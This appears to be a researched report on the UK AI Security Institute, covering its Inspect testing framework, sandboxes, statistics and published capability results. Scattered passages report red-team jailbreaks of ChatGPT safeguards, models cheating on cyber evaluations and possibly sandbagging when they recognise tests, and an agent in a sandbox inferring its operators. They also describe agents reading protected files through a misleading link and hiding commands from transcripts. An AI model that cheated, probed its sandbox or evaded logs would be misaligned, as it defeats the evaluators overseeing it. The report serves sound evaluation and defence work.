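# What the UK AI Security Institute Has Produced: Inspect, Model Tests and Research Grants

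## What the institute is and how its work can be judged

The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test the most advanced AI models, often before their developers release them to the public. They also publish free testing software, most notably the Inspect framework, and pay outside researchers to work on AI risks. The institute does not write rules or grant licences. It says on the government's website that its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI.

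### Origins and place in government

The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. A New York Times report carried by the Indian Express in May 2026 traced the idea to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of three AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised "even them". The technology investor Ian Hogarth recounted in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that when he arrived to lead the work in June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had only one AI researcher.

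In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration on AI safety. Eleven countries and the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to work together on safety testing. Sunak also announced at the summit that the Taskforce would become a permanent institute. DSIT's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three jobs: to test advanced AI systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. Its aim was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The Taskforce's other work, such as finding uses for AI in public services, stayed with DSIT's policy teams.

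The institute is part of DSIT rather than a separate public body. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described it in June 2025 as a directorate, or internal division, of the department. DSIT (2026) did not include it in its list of agencies and public bodies, which includes the Met Office. Ministers could therefore reshape the institute by announcement, and they have done so twice.

The first time was on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed Sunak's, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. According to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and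 it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work would not change, and ten days later he told the chair of a Commons committee that the new name "better reflects" its focus (Kyle, 2025). But the stated remit did narrow, since the founding paper had put biased outputs and discrimination among the subjects for early tests. The institute still kept much of its work on society. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute listed research on how AI systems might sway people's views and on how society can cope with AI in critical sectors.

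In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. Earlier documents describe the institute as part of DSIT. The crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko objected that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, which he equated to three generations of frontier models, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

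### Money and staff

Published figures for the institute's funding range from £66 million to £360 million, mostly because they cover different periods. The institute put its own funding at £66 million per financial year. The £240 million that Civil Service World reported in June 2025 was a multi-year award from the Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets in advance. The Indian Express reported £360 million without a breakdown. That figure must also span several years, and the Taskforce's £100 million and the Spending Review's £240 million would account for most of it.

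The £360 million is now out of date. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out an additional £120 million in October for testing, research and the development of technical standards. The Treasury gave this as a lump sum, so it cannot simply be added to the annual figure. The institute also has priority access to publicly funded computing power worth more than £1.5 billion, which matters because running large models takes a lot of computing power.

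Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a far smaller budget. Mint's *AI oversight* put British funding at £66 million a year and American funding at $10 million a year. At $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is about $88 million, so the British institute has close to nine times the annual budget. The Indian Express's figures give a ratio of 48 to 1 because they compare many years of British funding, £360 million (about $480 million), with the roughly $10 million that the American body would receive in 2026 alone.

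The institute has more than 100 staff in total. DSIT (2026) counted over 100 technical staff in its annual report, and the institute's website mentions policy, operations and strategy teams separately. The Indian Express gave a similar figure, "roughly 100 employees", for the whole institute. In May 2024 the institute had just over 30 technical researchers.

Many of these people came from the companies whose models they now test. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and the research leadership includes former team leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. After he joined, Hogarth sold his early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Salaries below the senior leadership go up to £145,000, and many staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies. The institute could hardly do its work without such recruits, but their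 backgrounds are also a reason to ask how independent its judgements are.

### Access without legal power

The institute cannot approve or block a model. DSIT wrote at the outset that the institute was "not a regulator", that it would not designate any system as safe, and that it would not be responsible for decisions to release one. In November 2024, Oliver Ilott, then the institute's director, and Leung wrote in *Our First Year* that the tests are not "government safety certificates". A developer that receives a worrying result decides for itself whether to fix the problem, delay the release or carry on.

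The institute also cannot demand a model in order to test it. The founding paper acknowledged that the institute's research would depend on access to the leading systems, for which it relied on pledges the companies had made to the Taskforce. In late 2024 Ilott and Leung mentioned government plans for a "statutory footing", meaning a basis in an act of Parliament, which they expected to bring more power and independence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, found that the institute still had no legal power to compel companies to share models and still relied on their goodwill.

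That goodwill was tested in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Politico broke the story on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that Anthropic had not supplied its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, whereas the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Henry de Zoete, by then the director, assured a parliamentary committee that the institute could still test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". The British government had no legal means of restoring access, which returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

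The Indian Express reported that the institute's researchers are not told how the top models are trained and created, but the institute claims "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and outsiders have few ways to check which is right. The institute keeps some results private because they contain sensitive material. A parliamentary question in January 2026 asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the same early access as Google DeepMind. Answering as a DSIT minister in *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) declined to give "a running commentary". In September 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee complained to the institute that its request for a meeting, made almost two months earlier, had not been confirmed until that week.

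### Terms used in testing

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations automatically put hundreds of questions to a model and score the answers. In others, known as red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get the model to produce something dangerous. The institute also runs uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with an AI model and others attempt it without one, and researchers measure the difference in results.

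A language model by itself only produces text. An *agent* is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out many steps on its own. The software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions is the *scaffold*. A poor scaffold can hide what a model is able to do, so a test score always reflects both. Because an agent can act, testers run it in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment meant to keep its actions away from real systems.

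To interpret a model's score, readers also need a *human baseline*, which is the score or time of human experts on the same task. Without one, they cannot tell whether a model that solves 60% of a set of problems is doing better than a specialist or much worse.

A *safeguard* is a measure meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse or filtering out certain answers. *Alignment* is whether a model reliably acts as its developers and users intend. Either can fail without the other. A criminal may persuade a well-aligned model to help despite its safeguards, and a badly aligned agent may do damage that nobody asked for.

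### Four questions for every product

The AI Security Institute's running list of publications, *Updates on AISI's work*, includes software tools, attacks on safeguards, experiments on voters and rounds of grants. No single measure suits all of these, but the same four questions apply to each.

Totals are a poor guide to what the institute has produced. Ilott and Leung counted 16 models tested in the first year. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, counted more than 30 by December 2025, and DSIT gave the same figure in July 2026. Such totals may count a quick automated run on a public model the same as a long expert examination of an unreleased one. Grant totals have a similar problem, since they include money awarded for research that may not be finished.

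**Is the result sound?** This depends on ordinary questions of method, such as how many people or test runs a study used and whether its comparison was fair. AI tests also have their own weaknesses. Evaluators may fail to draw out a model's full ability and so underestimate it, a problem DSIT identified in 2023. A model may also cheat, and in July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Outsiders cannot check results that stay private.

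**Who used it?** This question is easiest to answer for free software, because other organisations can name the tools they use, and hardest for advice to ministers. In April 2026 Narayan described the institute's role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions, but the public rarely sees which evidence led to which decision. Much of the available testimony also relies on the government's own accounts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write as outsiders and judge the institute "highly effective", but they rely on DSIT's annual report for the dozens of vulnerabilities the institute has found and on the institute's own blog for the spread of its tools. The claims may well be true, but their praise adds little independent confirmation.

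**What would have happened without it?** This is the hardest question to answer, because nobody can observe a world in which the institute did not act. In spring 2026, for example, its red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told the New York Times that companies receive such findings, try to fix the problem and report back. If OpenAI did fix this flaw, that would show that the institute had found a real problem and that the developer had acted on it. How much safer anyone became would still depend on how soon OpenAI's own testers would have found the flaw, and on whether the fix also stopped the next attack.

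The uncertainty would narrow if a developer said that it had missed a flaw until the institute reported it, or postponed a release because of a test result. Researchers could also compare models that the institute tested early with models it never tested. That comparison would be weak while access remains voluntary, because the companies most willing to hand over a model may also be the ones that take the most care with it.

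## How the Inspect testing framework works and who uses it

Inspect is a free Python package for building and running evaluations of language models. JJ Allaire, who had earlier founded the statistics software company RStudio, developed it during a sabbatical at the institute, as Husain recounted in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (2025), an annotated version of a talk by Allaire. The institute released the code in May 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. By mid-2025 the institute ran nearly all of its automated evaluations on Inspect, so a fault in the software could distort many of the institute's findings about models.

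Organisations used to write this kind of code separately. Allaire wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* in November 2024 that this led to duplicated work, little peer review and fewer evaluations than people wanted. Results were also hard to compare, because two teams can get different scores for the same model on the same questions if they word the prompt or mark the answers differently.

### From a sample question to a score

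An Inspect evaluation has three main parts, according to the opening page of *Inspect*, the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) documentation. The *dataset* is a table of questions, called samples, each with an input (the text for the model) and a target (the right answer or guidance for marking). The *solver* is the code that gets an answer from the model. The *scorer* compares that answer with the target. A *task* combines the three, and a user runs it with one command that names the task and a model.

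The documentation's first example is a version of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to check whether a person understands that others can hold false beliefs. In one sample, Hannah and Noah enter a patio where a sweater is in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model has to say where Hannah will look for the sweater, and the target answer is "pantry".

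The solver in this example adds an instruction to reason step by step, sends the question to the model, and then has the model criticise its own reply and write a better one. Suppose the final reply is that Hannah will look in the pantry, because she put the sweater there. The scorer sends this reply and the target to a grading model, which judges whether they match. A search for the word "pantry" would also pass this reply, but it would pass "she will not look in the pantry" too. Each sample counts as 1 if the reply matches the target and 0 if it doesn't, and the tested model's accuracy is the average over all samples.

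To test a second model, the user changes only the model's name in the command. Both models then get the same questions, instructions and marking. Changing the solver changes the test itself, for example by allowing the model to revise its answer.

According to AISI's *Tutorial*, the model under test grades its own answers unless the user names another model. A model that misunderstood a question could easily misjudge its answer as well, so a published score is hard to interpret without knowing which model did the grading. Many tests avoid the problem by using multiple-choice questions or answers that the software can match exactly. Users can also write their own scorers. The tutorial's example is for mathematics, where 2x+3 and 3+2x are the same answer but different text.

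Each run produces a log with the settings, every question and reply, the scores, the amount of text the model processed and any errors. Researchers can open the log in a browser, look up a single question and see why the model got it wrong. They can also turn a folder of logs into tables for statistical analysis.

### Agents, tools and sandboxes

The same structure works for agents, with a more elaborate solver. AISI gives the example of a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard form of hacking practice in which the player must find a piece of text, the flag, hidden on a computer. The agent gets one tool for typing commands and another for running Python code.

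To use a tool, the model writes a request with the tool's name and the details it needs, such as the command to run. Inspect carries out this *tool call* and adds the output to the conversation, and the model then writes its next message. The cycle continues until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit. In the example, the agent can exchange up to 30 messages and submit up to three answers, and the scorer checks whether the agent's submission contains the flag.

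These limits can affect an agent's score. An agent that Inspect stops at 30 messages might have found the flag at 40, and an agent that can try again after learning its first answer was wrong has an advantage over one allowed a single guess. The institute found that fixed budgets can systematically underestimate what agents can do, especially newer ones.

Inspect can also run agents that other people built. Its Agent Bridge intercepts an outside agent's requests to a model, sends them to the model under test and logs the exchange, as Husain explained. A companion package does this for commercial coding agents such as Claude Code. A person can take the model's place and do the same task at the command line, which gives researchers a human baseline under matching conditions.

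Inspect usually runs an agent's commands in a sandbox. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists support for three common systems. Docker creates containers, which are isolated but share the core of the host computer's operating system. Kubernetes manages containers across many machines. Proxmox runs complete virtual machines, which separate the agent more strongly from the host. Inspect also has a "local" option with no isolation, which Allaire warned users to choose only if the whole evaluation already runs inside another sandbox. In August 2025 the institute added the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit for running agent tests securely at larger scale.

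A sandbox can still leak information. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the first countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the research. The institute reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it tightened internet access and began to monitor evaluations as they ran after agents acted against real people during a test in July 2026.

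### From repeated attempts to a margin of error

A model may solve a problem once and fail on the next attempt because its output is partly random, so evaluators repeat each problem several times. In Inspect, a "task" is the whole test. The institute usually uses the word for a single problem when it reports results, and the calculation below follows that usage.

Suppose that an agent makes ten attempts at each of nine tasks. The numbers are invented.

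| Task | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in ten attempts | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Success rate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The nine rates add up to 4.5, so the mean success rate is 4.5 / 9, or 50%. The standard error estimates how much this mean would typically change if the evaluators drew another nine tasks of the same kind. It equals s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the rates and n is the number of tasks. The squared distances of the nine rates from 0.5 add up to 1.5. Dividing by n − 1 = 8 and taking the square root gives s = 0.43. The standard error is then 0.43/√9, or about 0.14. A rough 95% range, two standard errors either side of the mean, runs from 21% to 79%. Properly accounting for the small number of tasks would make it wider.

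Counting all 90 attempts separately makes the result look more precise than it is. With 45 successes and 45 failures, s = 0.50 and the standard error is 0.50/√90, or about 0.05, which narrows the range to between 39% and 61%. All ten attempts at task A succeeded and all ten at task I failed, so the later attempts added almost no information about how the agent would do on a new task. With 1,000 attempts per task, the same formula would give a standard error of about 0.005, although the evaluators would still have seen only nine tasks.

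More attempts give a more precise estimate of the success rate on each task. For a reader who cares only about these nine tasks, the standard error measures how much the mean would vary if the agent tried them all again, and it is about 0.03. The standard error based on 90 attempts is therefore too small for a claim about tasks in general and too large for a claim about these nine. Evaluations are usually meant to support claims about tasks in general, because an agent's skill at nine practice exercises matters little in itself.

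AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explains that the institute most often reports average pass rates, and acknowledges that an average can hide important detail. For example, an agent scores 50% whether it always solves the same half of the tasks or solves every task on half of its attempts. Only in the second case could it eventually solve every task with repeated attempts.

Real evaluations have more layers than this example, since attempts belong to tasks, and tasks belong to groups that share a subject or a token budget. In May 2025 the institute released HiBayES, a statistical package that models these layers together. Hierarchical models combine information across tasks while letting each task have its own difficulty, which helps when some tasks have had only a few attempts. Around the same time the institute published a statistical method for evaluations that use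 models as graders, which estimates the graders' reliability while also answering the evaluation's main question. This addresses an error that s/√n does not capture, because a grader that always scores too high raises every score without increasing their spread.

The newest statistical tool, optstop, came out in August 2026 and is meant to save money. Evaluators normally fix the number of attempts in advance, so they may keep repeating easy tasks long after the result is clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explained that optstop tracks uncertainty as the test runs and stops when the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, since a single success at a dangerous task may be the most important result of the test. Users can first try it on a finished evaluation, or have it report what it would have saved without stopping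 anything.

In the institute's tests, optstop removed between 57% and 97% of the planned trials without affecting the score estimates. The accompanying paper, *Knowing When to Stop*, gives these figures for a test of 200 items with ten attempts each, or 2,000 trials. At the top of the range only 60 trials remained, so at least 140 of the 200 items never ran. The order has to be random because, if the easiest questions came first, the run could stop before reaching any hard ones. The benchmarks the institute named were question sets and writing exercises, whereas the most expensive evaluations are long agent tests. Those usually have fewer trials, and the institute accepted that the percentage saved may be lower for them, though cutting even a few long trials can save a lot of computing.

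### Ready-made tests and shared infrastructure

Inspect provides building blocks for tests, but someone still has to write them. In November 2024 the institute, the non-profit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute launched Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests that run with a single command. Agent tests had been especially slow to set up because each needed its own computer environment. The collection began with dozens of tests, including SWE-Bench, in which a model fixes faults in real software, and Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. By June 2026 it held more than 200, according to AISI.

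Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains the collection and accepts code only from contributors it has approved beforehand, according to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0*. Others can report faults or list a test that they host themselves. This is more restrictive than the original invitation to anyone in the field, though central review may keep out poor tests. The maintainers have appealed for donations on the funding site Manifund. Manifund's *inspect evals* describes the collection as a replacement for unmaintained research code scattered across individual projects.

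The institute has also built extensions for particular fields. Inspect Cyber is for hacking tests, and the institute has used its own cyber suites to track how quickly agents are improving. ControlArena, from October 2025, is a library for experiments on AI control, the study of how people can use an agent safely even if it might be working against them.

In June 2026 the institute published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the systems that surround an evaluation. The guide has five layers. Evaluate is Inspect, and Isolate covers sandboxes, with stronger containment for riskier work. Connect manages access to companies' models, so that an organisation can audit calls and control costs. Run is the researcher's working environment, and Scale covers the supercomputing needed to host the largest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. AISI suggested that other organisations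 could use the guide to build "their own AISI". The guide links to code where the institute has released it, but only describes some parts.

### Reading what an agent did

An agent may fail a task because it lacks the skill, refuses on safety grounds or doesn't have a tool it needs. The score doesn't distinguish between these causes. The explanation is in the transcript, which records the agent's messages and tool calls, but an evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts.

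The institute and Meridian Labs, a company that Allaire founded, built Inspect Scout to search transcripts. Scout runs *scanners*, small programs that each look for one thing in a transcript. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* described scanners that detect refusals, attempts to use unavailable tools, and signs that a model knows it is being tested. The last matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently, for instance by deliberately doing badly. Many scanners use another language model to read the transcript and answer a question, such as whether the agent refused.

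These readers also make mistakes, so in its seven-step method the institute tells researchers to read some transcripts themselves before they design a scanner, and to check a sample of its results against human judgement afterwards. If the question is subjective, such as whether an output was harmful, several people may need to check the sample.

The American counterpart, CAISI, built a similar system on Inspect to catch models that cheat. It considered it infeasible to review every transcript by hand. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three models read each transcript with a list of known ways to cheat on that test. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10 and cited the relevant messages, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5.

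By 2026 a single transcript could be too long for one person to read, so the institute developed Transect, a package built on Scout that turns a long run into an interactive timeline. The user first describes the kind of evaluation and defines categories of activity. Some scanners then extract plain facts, such as how much text the agent produced at each turn. Others use language models to divide the run into phases and label them, and each label links to the passage it came from.

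*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated it on one attempt at automated research. An agent based on the model Claude Opus 4.7 received a brief drawn from a finished but unpublished machine-learning paper and had to produce its own manuscript. It generated 13 million tokens (words or parts of words), 89% of them from the 79 sub-agents to which it delegated work. The timeline showed that the agent spent its effort on operational work and on writing the manuscript, with little sign of a sustained stage of forming hypotheses, a pattern that someone judging only the finished paper could easily have missed.

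A single run cannot establish how AI agents do research in general, and Pilditch and colleagues presented theirs as a demonstration. They also acknowledged that an analyst can make a series of reasonable choices about the categories, the grading model and the unit of analysis and still reach a finding that nobody can reproduce. Transect records these choices and can show how often several models give the same label. But the models can all give the same wrong label, so only a comparison with something like an expert's validated judgement can show that the labels are right.

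Docent, a rival tool, lets users explore transcripts with a language model as an assistant, and commercial products such as LangSmith and Langfuse help companies monitor their AI applications. Transect is designed to apply one set of definitions to every run of the same kind of evaluation. That makes it more useful for comparing results over time, though someone has to write good definitions first.

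### Who uses Inspect

The best evidence of adoption is that at least four organisations besides the institute describe their own use of Inspect. Apollo Research is a London evaluator known for testing whether models scheme against their developers. Its *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024) announced that, after a three-month trial, it would give up its internal framework and build all new evaluations on Inspect. METR, an American non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, made the same change. METR's *Vivaria*, the web page for its earlier tool, recommends Inspect for new projects. METR has since built a cloud platform on top of Inspect, and its *Hawk* explains how the platform runs Inspect evaluations on many machines and uses Scout to search the transcripts.

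The research group Epoch AI, which publishes comparisons of AI models, says its internal evaluations are "powered by Inspect". CAISI calls Inspect the framework it uses to run evaluations, which makes it the clearest example of another government using the British software. In June 2026 the institute mentioned "other government institutions" without naming them. It is unclear whether the countries that jointly tested agents in a July 2025 exercise used Inspect, because the institute's summary covers only the subjects, which included fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

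The evidence that large AI companies use Inspect is weaker. In an account of a talk by Inspect's creator, Husain listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Grok, the model family of Elon Musk's company xAI, among the adopters. He included no statement from any of the companies and did not say how much they used it. A company could run one public benchmark on Inspect and use a private system for everything else. When the institute described Inspect's users two years after the release, it named only Apollo Research and METR, neither of which develops models.

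Public counts show steady growth. Allaire reported more than 50 contributors to the code in November 2024 and more than 100 from outside the institute in mid-2025, and the institute reported more than 240 in June 2026. The code is on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work and can star a project, much like bookmarking it, or copy it, which is called forking. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has the figures for October 2024 in its entry *Inspect* and those for August 2025 in a later entry. Good First Issue, a site that lists projects for volunteers, has the most recent ones.

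| | Autumn 2024 | Summer 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | over 50 | over 100 | over 240 |
| GitHub stars | 596 | 1,281 | 2,170 |
| GitHub forks | 108 | 286 | 550 |

Forks grew about fivefold in roughly 20 months, but neither forks nor stars prove that anyone ran an evaluation. The number of contributors is more informative because people seldom fix software they do not use, although a contributor may have corrected only a single line.

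In December 2025 the AI Security Institute claimed to have "the world's most widely used government-backed evaluation tools". This is plausible, because CAISI, the obvious competitor, uses Inspect itself. But few governments publish software of this kind, and the claim excludes tools from companies, universities and volunteers. Apollo Research and METR's adoption of Inspect is stronger evidence that it is useful, because both had a working alternative and made the effort to switch.

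### Faults and upkeep

Inspect changes quickly. AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists eleven releases between 6 and 31 October 2026. Four of them included what the developers label "breaking changes", which may stop a user's existing code from working. Someone who wants to reproduce an old result may need the old version of the software as well as the old test.

Some of the faults fixed that month could have changed scores. Two of the standard scorers gave full marks if stripping out details such as punctuation left the correct answer blank. When users ran several models from the Hugging Face library at once, Inspect could generate an answer with the wrong model or the wrong settings. The developers also corrected the order in which some tests send text and images, and warned that rerunning those tests might shift baselines. The changelog does not give the number of published results affected.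 The number may be small, since each fault occurred only in an unusual combination of circumstances.

Other fixes concerned containment. An agent in a Docker sandbox could set up a misleading link that made Inspect, which had wider permissions, read a protected file for it. Agents could also issue commands in a way that kept them out of the transcript, which was a serious gap because researchers rely on the transcript to find out what an agent did.

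Inspect's frequent fixes are partly a good sign, since a private framework may have just as many faults that outsiders never read about. But two organisations that both use Inspect may get the same wrong answer because of the same fault in it, and take their agreement as confirmation.

Inspect has other drawbacks for users. Apollo Research expected that moving its existing tests could take weeks, that new features would arrive more slowly than in software it controlled, and that a general tool would be more complicated than one made for its own needs. It also missed "type safety", which catches certain programming mistakes before the code runs. The trial persuaded it that Inspect was worth using despite these drawbacks, partly because Allaire's team often answered complex questions within hours and added many features by the next morning. That support depends on a small, committed group of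 developers, and Apollo Research was counting on them to maintain the software for "at least a few years".

### What users would have done without it

Without Inspect, Apollo Research and METR would probably have kept testing models with their own tools. Apollo Research had already run tens of thousands of samples on its internal framework, and METR had Vivaria, a working web application that others could download. Free tools could also run simpler benchmarks, such as the LM Evaluation Harness from the volunteer research group EleutherAI, which is older than Inspect. For these users, Inspect mostly saved labour and made cooperation easier. Apollo Research had found it "quite painful" to convert its tests for partners who used other software, and it hoped the field would settle on one standard.

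The institute has somewhat overstated how much work Inspect saved Apollo Research. In its June 2026 post, it said that Apollo Research switched because of "features which would take us months to build ourselves", in particular secure sandboxes and tools for studying a model's internal workings. But in 2024 Apollo Research wrote that it *expected* Inspect to add such features. It also listed features that Inspect already had and its own framework lacked, such as web browsing tools, but said it did not necessarily need them all yet.

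Inspect may have mattered more to organisations that had no framework of their own. A new government institute or a university group can now run an agent test without spending months building sandboxes and logging tools, and Apollo Research observed in 2024 that many independent researchers already used Inspect by default. Few of these smaller users have published what they would have done without it. CAISI had the resources to build its own system, but adopting Inspect gave it a common format with the British institute, and the two have jointly tested several models.

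## Public reports on model capability since 2024

The institute built Inspect to test models for the government and has published only some of the results. In May 2024 it released scores for five anonymous models. Later that year, it and the American government published joint reports on two named models. In December 2025 the institute published combined results from its tests of more than 30 unnamed systems. All of these reports cover biology, because officials want to know whether a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon.

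### Five anonymous models

In May 2024 AISI published its first technical results, for five language models already in public use. It called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, and disclosed only that they came from "major labs". Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether the institute had seen the latest versions.

Experts wrote more than 600 chemistry and biology questions, which the institute kept private. Some covered textbook biology, while others required knowledge of specific papers, laboratory experience or an understanding of laboratory robots. The human baseline came from experts with PhDs or relevant work experience, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Only two of them answered each basic biology question, and three answered each advanced chemistry question. Most of the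 models did about as well as these experts, though Green was slightly weaker and Yellow gave incomplete answers more often. When asked for code to run a laboratory robot, models sometimes used functions that did not exist.

A language model marked the answers. In less than 1% of cases, it passed an answer that human markers had failed, but it was less reliable on partly correct answers. The institute checked its marking with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two markers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.8 between human markers and 0.52 between human markers and the model. The finding about Yellow is less certain than the broader result because it depends heavily on partly correct answers.

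The institute also gave tools to three of the models and set them practical computing tasks. Purple and Blue completed between 20% and 40% of the tasks that would take a human expert less than an hour, and none of those that could take more than four hours. In other tests, models solved hacking exercises for school students, and simple attacks bypassed the models' safeguards.

### Joint tests with the American institute

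The next reports named the models tested. In November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a month later the two institutes reported on OpenAI's o1. US AISI has since become CAISI. Each institute ran its own tests, and they worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. They tested both models on biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and also tested Sonnet's safeguards.

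Staff tested the upgraded Sonnet during what US AISI and UK AISI called a "limited period" of access, and gave Anthropic their findings before release. The two institutes described the same arrangement with OpenAI. Anthropic released the model on 22 October and the public report came out on 19 November, so people could use the model for four weeks before they could see the results.

In the joint report, the two governments published only the American results on biology, which left outsiders unable to compare the two sets of tests, as MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* (2024) nevertheless found "significant shortcomings" in both the biology and the safeguard results. The Center, an advocacy group, used the findings to argue that government testing is important.

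### The Frontier AI Trends Report

In December 2025, the institute returned to leaving models unnamed in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which focused on models released between 2022 and October 2025. Until then, it had shared its results mainly with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Progress was fast in every area. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a human at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. The length of hacking tasks that models could finish was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI also reported that models were scoring higher on simplified self-replication tasks and becoming more persuasive, and that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. Open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, according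 to outside data. The lower figure came from a general index of benchmarks and the higher one from METR's measurements of task length.

Many of the charts show the best score that any model had reached by each date. This line never falls, even when most new models score below the record, so it doesn't show how a typical model performs. The dates cause a smaller distortion. AISI plotted each model at its first release date, but it tested later versions of some models from before 2025. Any improvement made after release is therefore counted at the earlier date, which makes progress look slower than it was.

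A better scaffold can also improve a model's performance after release. On SWE-bench, a public test of software repair, agents with the best outside scaffolds reliably beat the strongest models with only a basic one. In late 2024 a better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. A government that tests a model only on the day it comes out could miss such a gain.

AISI promised regular editions, but its list of publications included no second edition as of 25 November 2026, more than eleven months after the first. During 2026 it published separate studies instead, many of which named models such as Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3. Most of the capability tests that named a model were about hacking. The list included no update to the chemistry and biology scores, so the public scores still cover models only up to October 2025.

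### Questions, protocols and troubleshooting

The Trends Report used two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for chemistry and one for biology. They cover experimental design, laboratory techniques, scientific software output and general knowledge. Human experts scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. (AISI's text gives a range of 40% to 50% for PhD holders, which is slightly too high for biology.) Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best exceeded the expert baseline by up to 60%, which in biology means a score of roughly 61%. Models' performance in chemistry was behind but catching up.

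Experts scored 38% because the questions were hard, and perhaps also because biologists specialise. Someone who has spent ten years on plant genetics may know little about growing viruses, whereas a model is trained on text about both. The baseline also included people AISI considered equivalent to PhD holders, for example after four or more years in biosecurity policy, which may not involve laboratory work. A model that outscores this group has broader knowledge than its members, but it may still know less than a specialist in the topic of a given question.

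In a second group of tests, models wrote protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Two grading models marked each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 meant that it lacked at least one essential component and would not work. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. Researchers then followed some of the protocols in a laboratory to check the scores. AISI reported that these were feasible, but did not say how many were tried or how many failed. A full check would also include some protocols with low scores, since the grading models might reject instructions that work.

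Models did even better at troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment has gone wrong. The first model outscored the experts in mid-2024. By the end of 2025 every leading model AISI tested had done so, and the best scored almost 90% higher than the experts' 44%. Models took longer to beat the experts on questions with pictures, such as a photograph of bacterial colonies in a dish, and first did so in mid-2025.

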